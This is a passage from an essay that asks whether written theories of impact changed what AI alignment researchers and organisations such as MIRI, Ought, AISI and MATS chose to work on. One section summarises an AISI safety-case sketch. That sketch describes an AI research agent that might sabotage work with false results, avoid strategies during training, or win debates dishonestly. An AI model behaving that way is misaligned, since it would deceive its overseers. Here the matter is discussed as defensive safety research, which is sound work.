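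MIRI's staff drew different conclusions from the same written case. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory underlying the research, and a few kept working on it.

Soares was also unsure whether the programme had failed because of MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The right response depends on the cause, since it may be worth trying again after poor execution but not with a flawed theory. The 2018 account would have been more useful if it had included an early sign of each kind of failure.

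### From research to politics

Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and wrote up many of its background views, in bleak terms. In late 2021 Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Yet MIRI kept looking for a technical solution, and until 2023 it had much more hope of finding one than of seeing governments agree to stop. This suggests that writing down the analysis was not enough to turn MIRI away from technical research.

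In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It gave two main reasons. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public had also turned out to be more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the heads of three leading AI companies, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

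A piece of writing seems to have helped change MIRI's course, but not in the way that advocates of theories of impact have in mind. The *TIME* article was advocacy, and it mattered to MIRI's decision because of how readers reacted. Publishing it was something like a test of the assumption that the public would dismiss the subject. The strategy update appeared in 2024, after MIRI had changed course, so it can't have caused the change.

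Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter objected to the pessimism behind the strategy. By their count, only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them thought alike, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. Writing the strategy down gave both critics something precise to disagree with, but MIRI kept to it.

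MIRI's stated objective is now to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (MIRI, 2024). A member of its communications team wrote on the EA Forum that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky made the case for a shutdown to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Ought's experiments with people

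Ought, a nonprofit research lab, began by asking how a person could check the work of an AI system that knows far more than they do. The person might manage if they could split the check into pieces small enough to understand. Ought called this factored cognition, and tested it with human volunteers and contractors because the language models of the time were too weak.

Participants in Ought's experiments at first split up a task and did the pieces. In March 2019 Ought had them split up the evaluation of somebody else's answer instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the change. Two concern how the results would eventually be used to train AI. If a system can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability from tiny steps. Training also needs a measure of which answers are better, which an evaluation provides and a demonstration doesn't.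 The third reason is that checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku. The fourth came from the experiments, in which any interesting task broke up into an enormous tree of smaller ones.

This switch is the best example in Ought's history of reasoning about impact affecting a choice. A researcher who only wanted to know how groups of people solve problems would have had no reason to care about training signals. But Ought published its reasons in October, seven months after the switch, and without an earlier draft we can't tell whether anyone wrote them down before deciding. The switch was also fairly small, since Ought was still studying the same idea with the same kind of participants.

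In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album without reading the review. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, but one was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each question, and a different judge chose between them, which could lead to further questions handled the same way. Nobody could misquote the review.

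Checking still produced the enormous trees that Ought had hoped it would avoid. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months, and the judge at the top still had no answer. A later experiment used short arguments and showed each participant only one step. It caught some of the bad arguments, but participants disagreed so often about whether a step was valid that Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments of one to five steps.

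These results could have counted against factored cognition, or just against one way of testing it. Ought leaned towards the second reading and listed changes that should help, including larger trees and different instructions. Its chief operating officer, who posts on LessWrong as jungofthewon, wrote that people could forever trade examples for and against breaking up tasks, and asked how the field could get better at updating on results. She suggested, among other things, working out what preregistration, which means publishing predictions and methods before collecting data, would look like in alignment. If Ought had published such a prediction in 2018, it would have known what to conclude from the unfinished trees.

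### A theory of change for a product in use

Ought ended the experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit (Ought, 2020). Elicit started as a tool that forecasters used to turn their beliefs into probabilities. *Judgmental forecasting today* (Ought, 2020) describes forecasting as valuable in itself and as a "proving ground" for safely handing over thinking to machines. Ought planned for people to do most of the work at first, with Elicit taking over more of the reasoning as it learned from them.

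Ought explained in its announcements why it built Elicit, but not why it stopped the experiments. The brittle results may have contributed. The technology was also changing fast. In October 2019 Ought wrote that machine learning wasn't advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, and a year later it was planning features around language models. Ought also wrote in the 2019 post that it would automate its participants' work over time and build a platform to answer open-ended questions. The written plan therefore included a product before the experiments ended, but it doesn't explain why Ought moved when it did.

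Elicit soon changed direction again. As part of the forecasting work, Ought had built Ergo, a software library for combining forecasts from models with human judgement. When a user asked in August 2022 why Ought had abandoned it, Ought replied that for many questions the real obstacle was the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, which better forecasting software wouldn't remove. By building the software and working on forecasts, staff had learned that their assumption about what forecasters needed was wrong, and Elicit became a tool that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought might have listed the assumption in a theory of impact beforehand, but probably only a conversation with forecasters or an early version of the tool could have shown that it was wrong.

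In April 2022, when about 1,500 people were already using Elicit every month, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set out the case for it in *Ought's theory of change*. They described two ways to build an AI system. Developers can train it on final results, but it may then learn to produce results that only look good. Or they can build it from steps that people understand and check each step, which should be safer and should also help with questions whose outcome nobody will know for decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected the field to find it hard to leave whichever approach became entrenched, especially training on results, so they wanted to make the safer one competitive early and meant Elicit to show that this was possible.

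This theory is coherent and connects the product to the earlier experiments better than the 2020 announcements did. But the document came after the decision to build Elicit, so it can't have caused that decision. It was written for people who wanted to know why an alignment lab was making a research assistant. Some readers had found the connection to alignment hard to see, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, the co-founder, who posts as stuhlmueller, recommended the document as a "new post explaining the connection".

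Ought's staff gave a more personal account of the decision in their question-and-answer session in August 2022. They thought that a method built around reasoning steps that people endorse needs people who want to use those steps, and that a product brings such people in. Building a product also gave them faster feedback, and as a team, Ought wrote, "we just like building things". They doubted that they would have built a product if they had been working on a more theoretical problem, such as how to get a model to report everything it knows. These are good reasons, and the theory of change contains parts of them, but it doesn't mention the team's tastes or suitability for the work.

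Publishing the theory did draw objections from readers, who asked whether a tool for better reasoning would also speed up dangerous AI research, and whether Ought should put less effort into a popular product and more into safe design. Ought answered that if Elicit greatly helped AI research in general, it would greatly help safety research too. It admitted that it wasn't supporting safety researchers very well yet, said it was moving in that direction, and promised to adjust its plans if the harms turned out to outweigh the benefits. It didn't say what it would measure or how much harm would lead it to change its plans.

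Ought continued the same work. By August 2022 about 10,000 people a month were using Elicit. In September 2023 an independent board sold the intellectual property to a new company with the same mission, and most of the staff moved there (Ought, 2023). The stated purpose was to let Elicit raise money and grow. It isn't wrong for an organisation to carry on as before after publishing an impact analysis, and the analysis may have been correct.

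### How a safety case produces a list of projects

Ought's setup, in which honest and malicious experts argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, closely resembles a technique called debate. In debate, two AI models argue about an answer, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist at AISI, proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. AISI's alignment team has since used it to generate research projects.

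The team starts with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nobody can yet write a complete one for an AI system more capable than the people judging it, so the team writes a sketch that assumes the missing parts and lists them. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, perhaps by producing false results. The company trains the agent by debate to make it honest, and keeps training it while it works. The argument that the agent is safe then depends on four claims, and it is fairly easy to think of ways each could be false.

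| Claim in the sketch | A way it could be false |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate. | The agent avoids trying some strategies during training, so it never learns to use them. |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest. | A dishonest debater can win with an argument that its opponent can't refute. |
| The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use. | It meets situations that its training didn't prepare it for. |
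| The company can tolerate a few errors. | A single false result does serious damage. |

Each weakness becomes a research question. The first is how to guarantee that the agent explores enough strategies, and the second is how to design rules under which honesty is the winning strategy. In its research agenda, published the same month as the sketch, the team describes turning these gaps into well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. It then looks for experts in those fields who don't work on alignment, and tries to fund them to start. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with partners in several countries, to pay for this kind of research.

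With this method, researchers write the argument first and then choose projects to fill its gaps, so if writing ever leads to new projects, it should do so here.

### From a gap to a theorem

The best-known threat to the second claim is the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a thousand-step argument. At least one step must be wrong, but finding it would take more computing power than either debater has. The honest opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. Someone could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed or sound.

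In June 2025, about six weeks after the sketch, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step, and only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent.

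The proof requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. The researchers have therefore made progress by replacing a large assumption with a narrower one. The result also concerns what happens when both sides play well. It doesn't show the first claim in the table, that real training produces models that play well.

The project matches a gap in the sketch almost exactly, but work on the proof almost certainly began before the sketch, since the proof appeared only six weeks later. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. The three researchers who wrote the June paper had also published a related paper in 2023 on the computing power that debaters need. Irving worked on both the sketch and the proof, so both probably came from his long interest in debate. The sketch may have made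 the problem's importance clearer to others, but these three would very likely have worked on it anyway.

The fund is a better place to look for an effect. A complexity theorist who had never considered alignment may now be working on a question from AISI's list. The grant money alone could explain why she works on alignment at all, but not why she chose that question. If the list came from the sketch, the writing influenced her choice.

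AISI could have produced a similar list without a safety case, by asking Irving and a few colleagues which problems worried them. The most convincing evidence for the method would be a problem that nobody had named until a safety case sketch required a solution to it, and that an outsider then solved with the fund's money. Obfuscated arguments don't meet that standard, because the field had known about them for more than four years.

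### The cases against the four tests

The table sets these decisions beside DeepMind's.

| Decision | Order: did the writing come first? | Content: did it give the reason acted on? | Rival causes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind cuts back sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Yes, by years, but the team first did more of this work | Only loosely | Failed experiments, sceptical colleagues | Gao, with the same published results, kept the ambitious goal |
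| MIRI drops its 2017 programme, 2020 | Yes, by two years | Yes: the work had to finish before AGI | Poor results, a deadline MIRI already believed in, new working arrangements | Some colleagues kept working on it |
| MIRI turns to policy, 2023 | Partly: the pessimism was in writing, the new plan was not | Half of it | New AI models, a receptive public | Thiergart preferred research |
| Ought switches to evaluating answers, 2019 | Unknown: it published its reasons seven months later | Yes | Unmanageably large trees of tasks | None |
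| Ought builds Elicit, 2020 | A general plan did; the theory of change came after | Partly | Brittle results, better language models, a team that likes building | None |
| Ought keeps Elicit after publishing its theory, 2022–23 | Yes | No change to explain | Growing use, need for funding | None |
| Irving and colleagues repair debate, 2025 | No: they already worked on the problem | Yes | Long-standing interest in debate | They would probably have done it anyway |
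| AISI funds outsiders to fill gaps, from 2025 | Yes, by design | Yes, where a project answers a listed gap | Grant money | None yet |

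## What do researchers say the writing did to their own choices?

Few researchers who changed their minds about what to work on credit a theory of impact. Daniel Tan and Andrew Critch each published an explanation of why they had taken up different work, but both wrote it after they had moved. Alex Turner listed the objections to his own research project and then continued it for about three years. The testimony in favour of writing comes mainly from outside technical alignment. Some is from an institute that studies happiness, and some is from a man who says in the same discussion that he is suspicious of strategy documents.

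### Tan and Critch explain their moves

At the end of December 2024, Tan (2024) announced in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he was leaving mechanistic interpretability for "prosaic interpretability", by which he meant working out how models think from what they do, without starting from a theory of neural networks. He gives plenty of reasons, but he wrote them down after making the decision. He begins by saying that he has decided, and he had already arranged to work through MATS in January with Owain Evans, whose experiments on language models he admired.

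Most of the reasons come from research that had gone badly. Tan wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and the field's methods hadn't brought him closer to an answer. He had worked on SAEs in the training phase of Nanda's MATS group. He had also looked inside Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the components that make it refuse requests, and largely found nothing interesting. He blames his own research taste and a lack of mentors as well, but thinks the biggest issue was that he didn't enjoy working on methods. (Nanda also pointed to case studies, rather than a document, when he explained his team's pivot.)

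A theory of impact has little to do with this. In a reply that appears to be his, Tan defends keeping the word "interpretability", arguing that his new field probably has much the same theory of change as the old one. If so, he changed his methods without changing his theory.

In July 2024, before he left mechanistic interpretability, Tan published some rough thoughts criticising the field, titled *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. He made a similar complaint in December, when he said that researchers can't agree on what a "feature" of a network is. The July post might therefore pass the tests of order and content. But Tan also said in December that he had spent the last six months trying to make progress on mechanistic interpretability, nearly all of them after the July post. By his own account, he left because he tried for another five months and didn't make progress.

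The list of reasons also grew after Tan published it. In the comments on *Why I'm Moving*, someone argued that mechanistic interpretability would be the best approach if there were plenty of time, but that powerful AI would probably arrive too soon. Tan seems to have agreed that this was the crux, although he doesn't discuss in the essay when powerful AI will arrive. The comments also include passages cut from the essay. In one, he describes a "mech interp bubble", in which people drift towards problems that only others in the bubble care about. In another, he says that the work had taught him little about training or evaluating language models. A young researcher could easily change fields for either reason.

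Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, sets out a much more explicit theory in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). In October 2024, he put the chance that humanity dies out because of AI at about 85 percent. He assigned 35 points of this to people losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and the other 50 to a slower process in which people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines, until no industry depends on keeping humans alive. He thinks industries that serve people and have no use to machines, of which healthcare is his favourite, could resist this if they stay rich and influential enough to lobby for their customers' survival.

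Andrew Critch was already working in healthcare when he wrote the 2024 essay explaining his business. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he has since spring 2022 been full-time chief executive of Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents. The company first planned to make a video game in which researchers could test AI systems, and moved to healthcare later.

Earlier writing may have influenced Critch's choices more. In 2021 he published a diagram of the industries that machines would need to manage without people, and he reuses it in the essay. He says he took most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to realise he should go into business, and the diagram could have helped persuade him. It is harder to see how the theory could have moved him from games to healthcare, because his list of industries that serve people includes entertainment. He also has reasons for liking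 healthcare that don't depend on the theory. For example, he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity doesn't survive.

One commenter wrote that they hadn't believed the theory of change at the time and still didn't. They also doubted that the post had brought anyone else into the work for the right reasons.

### The Happier Lives Institute asks its audience

Michael Aird, whose workshop slides MATS later put on its reading list, posted *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* on the EA Forum in 2020. He began the thread with only two examples, one of which he had helped draw at his former employer, Convergence Analysis, and by December he knew of six.

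The other example came from Michael Plant, founder of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve people's happiness. He replied that making the theory of change had been useful and "quite a painful process". The staff had to state their assumptions and talk them through. They then surveyed some of the people they hoped to influence, asking what worried them about measures of happiness and what new information would make them more likely to use such measures. The institute based its research agenda for the year on the answers.

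This is a better case than Tan's or Critch's because the theory came before the agenda and the link between them is easy to follow. Research on happiness does good only if somebody uses it, so the staff surveyed the likely users about what they needed. A researcher who just found happiness interesting might never have done that.

Plant doesn't name any question that the institute dropped, or any it took up that it would otherwise have ignored. He thinks that without the exercise the plan would have been less thoughtful and each member of staff would have had a different one in mind. Even if he is right, the better plan might have led to many of the same studies. Some of the effects he credits to the theory also came from the survey. His colleague Barry Grimes called the theory of change essential, but for communications. It affected the institute's intended audiences, writing style and branding,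 which are not choices of research project.

Other people in MichaelA's thread (Aird's name on the forum) reported similar benefits. At Convergence, the diagram helped staff think of ways to measure their progress. One of the two staff members at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute said that drawing diagrams had helped them reach a shared understanding. Neither group mentioned abandoning a line of work.

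A commenter called ddavies suggested why such reports might be rare, at least outside effective altruism. Someone who discovers that their research has no route to impact may have spent years training for it, and they or their colleagues could lose their jobs if they say so. It is easier not to check, which would explain why people avoid writing a theory of impact.

### Turner lists the objections and carries on

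Alex Turner did look into this. As a doctoral student in 2018, he began working on impact measures, which are ways to penalise an AI system for large side effects. A robot told to clean a room might break a vase on the way, and discouraging big changes in general seemed easier than listing everything the robot should leave alone. Turner's measure penalised a system for any change in how well it could achieve a range of randomly chosen goals.

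Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker, recommended Turner for funding because he liked the way Turner worked. He thought it very unlikely that impact measures would lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and he relied on other researchers who were more excited about them. Turner responded in 2019 by publicly asking for the best reasons for pessimism. He wrote that he wouldn't argue and would push back only to clarify. He then set a timer for five minutes and listed his own reasons.

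Several of the objections on the list would be fatal if true. A company in a race might leave out a safety measure that slows its system down. If many developers can build powerful AI, the first to set the penalty too low would put everyone in danger. And the world might go wrong gradually, as the researcher Paul Christiano had argued, in which case there may be no single large impact to penalise. Turner wrote that he either agreed with each objection or could see why an intelligent critic would raise it.

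Turner did nearly what advocates of theories of impact recommend. He publicly wrote down the assumptions that could fail, early enough that it could have saved him years. But he later published his reasons for excitement about impact measures and kept working on them until June 2022.

His theory of impact did change. In a later discussion he accepted, at least for the moment, that an AI with a low impact can't do anything very ambitious, but said this didn't affect the main reasons he was by then excited about the work. It was making his concepts clearer and helping him to prove mathematically when AI systems will tend to seek power. These may be good reasons, and they led to two papers on power-seeking. But he had lost his original justification for the project and continued it with a new one.

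In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner wishes he had done a different exercise, putting together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, which Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, advised him to do in the summer of 2019. Turner remembers feeling uncomfortable because he wouldn't have known which problems went where, and telling himself that it made more sense to read more papers first. He now calls this "a rationalization, plain and simple". He proved theorems about well-defined problems instead, because that felt good. He thinks he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier".

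Filan's picture was never drawn, but it might have worked where the list of objections had not. A list of objections to one project doesn't include alternatives, whereas a picture of the whole problem would have shown Turner the parts that nobody was working on.

A colleague's idea finally led Turner to change topics. In spring 2022 Quintin Pope brought him a new way of thinking about alignment, which began from the question of why neuroscientists don't rewire their own brains for pleasure. Within days Turner gave it about a 5 percent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. He then noticed that he had lost hope in the older approaches, including his own, although Pope's theory contained no particular objection to them. Turner suspects that he'd had little hope for some time, and that it only became "emotionally safe" to admit this once he had something else to believe in. He was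 also finishing his PhD, when many people change topics anyway.

Turner moved again at the end of 2022, from theory to experiments. One of the three reasons he gives is that Critch had persuaded him that arguing on the internet isn't very productive.

Another researcher, who had also moved on from impact measures, asked in the comments on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* why Turner regretted the power-seeking work. Turner replied with something very like a theory of impact. He suggested imagining someone who looks back from a future in which alignment is solved and says that it might not have been without his research on power-seeking. He didn't find this believable. The other researcher did, and added that the paper was already useful for explaining the danger to sceptical colleagues. Turner had warned that this kind of story can make almost any research look pointless. In this case, both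 specialists knew the work well, and the story didn't change either one's view of it.

In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, told an older story about a scientist who thought hard about the importance of his work but didn't change it. Hamming joined the chemists for lunch and asked what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of these they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. They didn't want to eat with him after that. But in the autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the question all summer. McCall said he hadn't changed his research, but he thought it had been well worthwhile.

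McCall soon became head of his department, and Hamming says he never heard of the others at the table again. Hamming tells this as a success, and perhaps the summer's thinking did make McCall a better scientist. It could equally be that the sort of chemist who takes such a question seriously was going to do well in any case. McCall doesn't seem to have written anything down, so the story is about thinking rather than writing. But it is a useful warning about testimony. If McCall had filled in a form that asked whether the exercise was worthwhile, he would have said yes. (MATS asks its fellows to rate their research plans.)

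### A heat map and the changes of 2017

Lukas Gloor described a slower effect in Aird's thread. He had worked on strategy at the Effective Altruism Foundation, a European organisation that researched how to reduce future suffering. In one of his documents he listed things the foundation could try to accumulate, such as money, influence, contacts with other effective altruism groups and sympathetic computer scientists. He then asked how useful each would be in futures where different interventions mattered most. A colleague helped him turn the results into an Excel heat map, weighted by how probable they thought each future was.

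The exercise helped Gloor work out what he disliked about the foundation's direction in 2015 and 2016. The foundation had little to do with other effective altruism organisations and was building up its strength through animal advocacy, thinking it might switch to other causes later. The documents "didn't lead to many important changes right away", but in 2017 the foundation made major changes that, according to Gloor, strongly reflected his conclusions.

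By Gloor's account, the writing came before the changes and contained the reasons for them, which can't be said of most of the alignment cases. A survey taken a month after he finished the heat map would have recorded no effect, because the changes came later. But Gloor is the only source for this account. He kept the document private because it was unpolished and he worried that listing people as resources would look manipulative. He says it clarified objections he already had, so he might have argued for the same changes without it. He also doesn't say what else happened before 2017, or whether colleagues who never read it had come to agree with him for their own reasons.

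Gloor himself is sceptical that theory of change documents help a small organisation to focus, particularly if it has hired people for their ability to prioritise. He says such people already think about routes to impact with every decision. When someone asks him to write a theory of change, he wonders who it is for, since it means tediously writing down what many of his colleagues already know, and the result is too simple to use. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher whom Aird quotes in the thread, says that someone's best written version of an idea can be "dumber than your real internal sense of it", and that in that case it may be better to follow the internal sense.

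Gloor still saw a use for strategy and writing. He preferred to have one person write up what could be improved and the core staff discuss it, choose the most important questions and record what they would do. He also accepted that formal documents probably become more useful as an organisation grows.

Max Daniel replied that good daily judgement doesn't replace planning, because the two deal with different decisions. Most daily decisions come up without anyone looking for them, such as when a researcher is invited to give a talk or a member of staff has a free month. Daniel agreed that a written plan adds little to these. But daily work doesn't prompt people to ask whether they have considered all the ways to reach their goal, or how they would know early on that they were failing. He described a good planning process as a "glorified checklist" that makes leaders look at such questions before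 it is too late. He had seen managers decide to evaluate a programme some years after it began, and then find that nobody had recorded what the participants were like at the start.

Gloor's heat map fits this reply well. An invitation or a free month would not have led him to compare the foundation's whole strategy across several possible futures. Daniel's own examples are less relevant because they concern how to run a programme, not which research to do. He also admitted that most people who ran effective altruism organisations disagreed with him, and that he had moved somewhat towards their view because they had at least as much experience as he did. Some of these disagreements had been large enough to decide which job he took. This may be the clearest case in the thread of strategic planning changing what somebody worked on, though not in the way anyone intended.

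### Can people report their own reasons?

All of this testimony depends on people knowing why they did what they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have.

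Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgements and instead offer a plausible cause. As evidence, they noted that people who had only read a description of an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave, and that both groups could be wrong in the same way. Tan's explanation is open to this doubt, because anyone who heard that a researcher's experiments had failed for six months would guess that he left because of the failures. That may well be why he left, but his saying so is weaker evidence than it appears.

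Later critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If people examine identical stockings from left to right and favour whichever pair they looked at last, position affects their choice only by making the last pair seem better to them, and the shoppers reported that impression. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people are fairly reliable when they say what they are thinking while working on a problem, but much less so when they explain afterwards why they did something.

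Changing fields also takes months, unlike choosing stockings, and people discuss it with their friends. Tan and Turner probably report accurately which arguments they considered. They are less likely to know how much each argument influenced them, or whether an offer from an admired researcher made the old field's faults look worse.

Turner's five-minute list is the best evidence in any of these cases by Ericsson and Simon's standard, because it records what he thought in 2019 rather than what he remembered later. It partly supports his retrospective, in which he says he hadn't wanted to admit how little hope he had, but it also complicates that account because he had published the objections himself three years earlier. He may have written down each objection without acknowledging what they implied together.

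The doubt applies equally to people who give writing no credit. Turner might have kept worrying about the list until Pope came along, and he could have forgotten it by the time he wrote his retrospective. A researcher might not notice the effect of an old document, just as the shoppers didn't notice the effect of position.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised a different objection to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. Many of the experiments compared two groups that had been through different conditions, and Smith and Miller argued that it was unfair to expect members of one group to know how they would have behaved in the other. The same problem limits what can be learned from Plant's testimony. He knows what the Happier Lives Institute did after it wrote its theory of change, but he is guessing when he says that the plan would otherwise have been worse.

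## What does a training programme that requires such writing show?

MATS requires every fellow to write a theory of impact, so its records, unlike most personal accounts, should also cover people who wrote one and carried on as before. This makes MATS one of the few places in alignment where someone could count how many people changed what they chose to work on. MATS has published grades, ratings and survey answers, but not that count. It most clearly credits the writing with making fellows more confident about applying for grants.

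### Three parts and several readers

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 fellows who did ten weeks of research under a mentor, most of them in Berkeley. Each fellow had to submit a research plan with three parts: a threat model, meaning the way AI might do harm that motivated the project (20 points out of 100); a theory of change for reducing that threat (40 points); and a plan of activities and outputs (40 points).

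Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76. MATS used the grades to give feedback, to measure its own success and to help decide who could stay for about three and a half more months. Many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for much of this early-career research.

The rubric that MATS gave its summer 2024 fellows covers much of what advocates of theories of impact want. Graders check whether the plan states its key assumptions and the ways the project could fail. But the rubric gives no points for comparing the project with an alternative, or for saying what result would end it. The closest items concern whether the results will show whether the project succeeded, and how the timetable would change if the work went badly. Someone building the probe from the invented example could write that a simpler check might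 catch just as many flaws, earn credit for stating the assumption, and go on building the probe.

MATS expected the plan to take five to eight hours and told fellows that the task "should not get in the way of conducting research".

### Halfway through the project

In winter 2023–24 the plan was due about five weeks into the research phase, at its halfway point. Nanda's ten fellows had been working on their projects for longer, because they started them in a two-week sprint in December and continued them in Berkeley. The plan therefore came too late to influence most fellows' first choice of project, but it could have influenced later choices.

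A fellow who wanted to change course usually had to persuade a mentor. Mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' projects, and some assigned a topic or offered a list of topics. MATS found that only about a quarter of fellows in the previous cohort had complete control over their research direction.

The incentives also favoured carrying on. Suppose a fellow discovers in week five that her project depends on a false assumption. If she says so and starts again, she has five weeks to produce something for the closing symposium. Her mentor, who may have suggested the old project, has to decide whether to endorse her for the extension, and a funder will want to know what she has achieved. She can avoid all this by describing the assumption as a risk. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension that winter, and the Long-Term Future Fund funded 30 of the 42 who applied to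 it. A fellow with a weak application could easily have missed out on a place.

By week five, though, a fellow has some early results and can judge her assumptions better than she could on the first day. Under the summer 2024 instructions, fellows also outline their work after the programme and may deviate somewhat from the plan in their research. A fellow might finish her current project and choose a different one for the extension. If the writing changes any choice at MATS, it is probably that one. But the same instructions present the plan as practice in explaining one's research "persuasively and tactfully" to funders, and such practice is poorly suited to finding out whether the research is worth doing.

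According to MATS, some fellows in summer 2023 neglected the plan because they weren't applying for the extension, or because they already had funding and didn't expect the grade to matter much. Some mentors told their fellows to prioritise their research over the plan. These fellows and mentors apparently didn't expect writing the plan to improve the research enough to justify a day's work.

### What the fellows reported

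The winter cohort rated its own abilities at the start and end of the programme.

| Ability | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge about alignment research | +1.93 |
| Technical skill | +1.53 |
| Research taste | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 |

Fellows thus reported the smallest gain in the ability the plan was most directly meant to develop. The previous cohort answered differently worded questions, but it also rated its improvement lowest in theory of change, at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for technical skill.

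None of these numbers isolates the effect of writing a plan. The winter fellows also attended discussions of AI strategy, could go to a workshop on theories of change led by Michael Aird, and talked to mentors and to each other. No comparison group did all this without writing a plan. The question was also very broad, because a fellow could give herself full marks only if she had both a strong understanding of how AI might develop and a project based on a well-developed theory of change. Her score could rise a lot from reading about AI, even if she never reconsidered her project.

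Research taste is more relevant to whether researchers change what they work on, because Rocket and colleagues count knowing when to stop or redirect a line of research as part of it. Fellows who rated themselves 3 out of 10 were reporting that they often weren't confident about this without help. The average gain suggests that some became more willing to trust their own judgement, but it doesn't show that they dropped any research as a result.

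The retrospective's evaluation of the plans gives only scores and concludes that most fellows can write and present a research plan effectively. It doesn't mention anyone changing their project because of a plan. The closest evidence about changes of direction is in a passage on careers. The number of fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle fell during the winter programme, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows had "focused more deliberately on a publishable project instead of pivoting repeatedly", which matched the staff's impression. If so, fellows changed direction less often that winter. Both cohorts wrote plans, so the requirement doesn't explain the difference.

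MATS asked fellows to rate seminars on a scale where 10 out of 10 meant the seminar had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. The average was 6.8. The same scale would suit the research plan, but the retrospective reports no such rating for it.

A few comments describe something like the effect advocates hope for. One summer fellow had become "more critical about thinking if what I'm doing fixes anything", and another was more realistic about research agendas, but both were describing MATS as a whole. A winter fellow said that a research manager, a staff member who holds regular check-ins, had given them space to question what they were working on. This happened in conversation, and the fellow didn't say whether the project changed. One mentor thought the research manager had helped the team choose a direction, but that the team would probably have chosen the same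 one more slowly without that help.

The effect on grant writing is better documented. At the start of the winter programme, 69 percent of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident. Rocket and colleagues credit workshops on grants and theories of change, as well as the plan, which MATS had redesigned around the Long-Term Future Fund's application. This confidence benefits young researchers, but they can gain it without changing projects.

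### More depends on the plan now

Later cohorts still had to write plans. In summer 2025, MATS invited ten teams to give talks based on theirs (MATS, 2025). The winter 2026 cohort also wrote its plans, by then called Fellow Research Plans, in the middle of the programme, and several teams again based talks on them (MATS, 2026).

The extension has also grown to between six and twelve months, and about three quarters of fellows continue into it. MATS (2026) told applicants for the summer programme that admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of two pieces of work, a poster and a second piece that has in the past been a project proposal or research plan. Blind review should reduce favouritism, but it also gives fellows more reason to make the project sound good, because reviewers have only the document to go on. More therefore depends on the writing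 than before, but fellows still usually settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks, and nothing in MATS's descriptions shows that the writing now comes before that choice.

### Do better plans go with better research?

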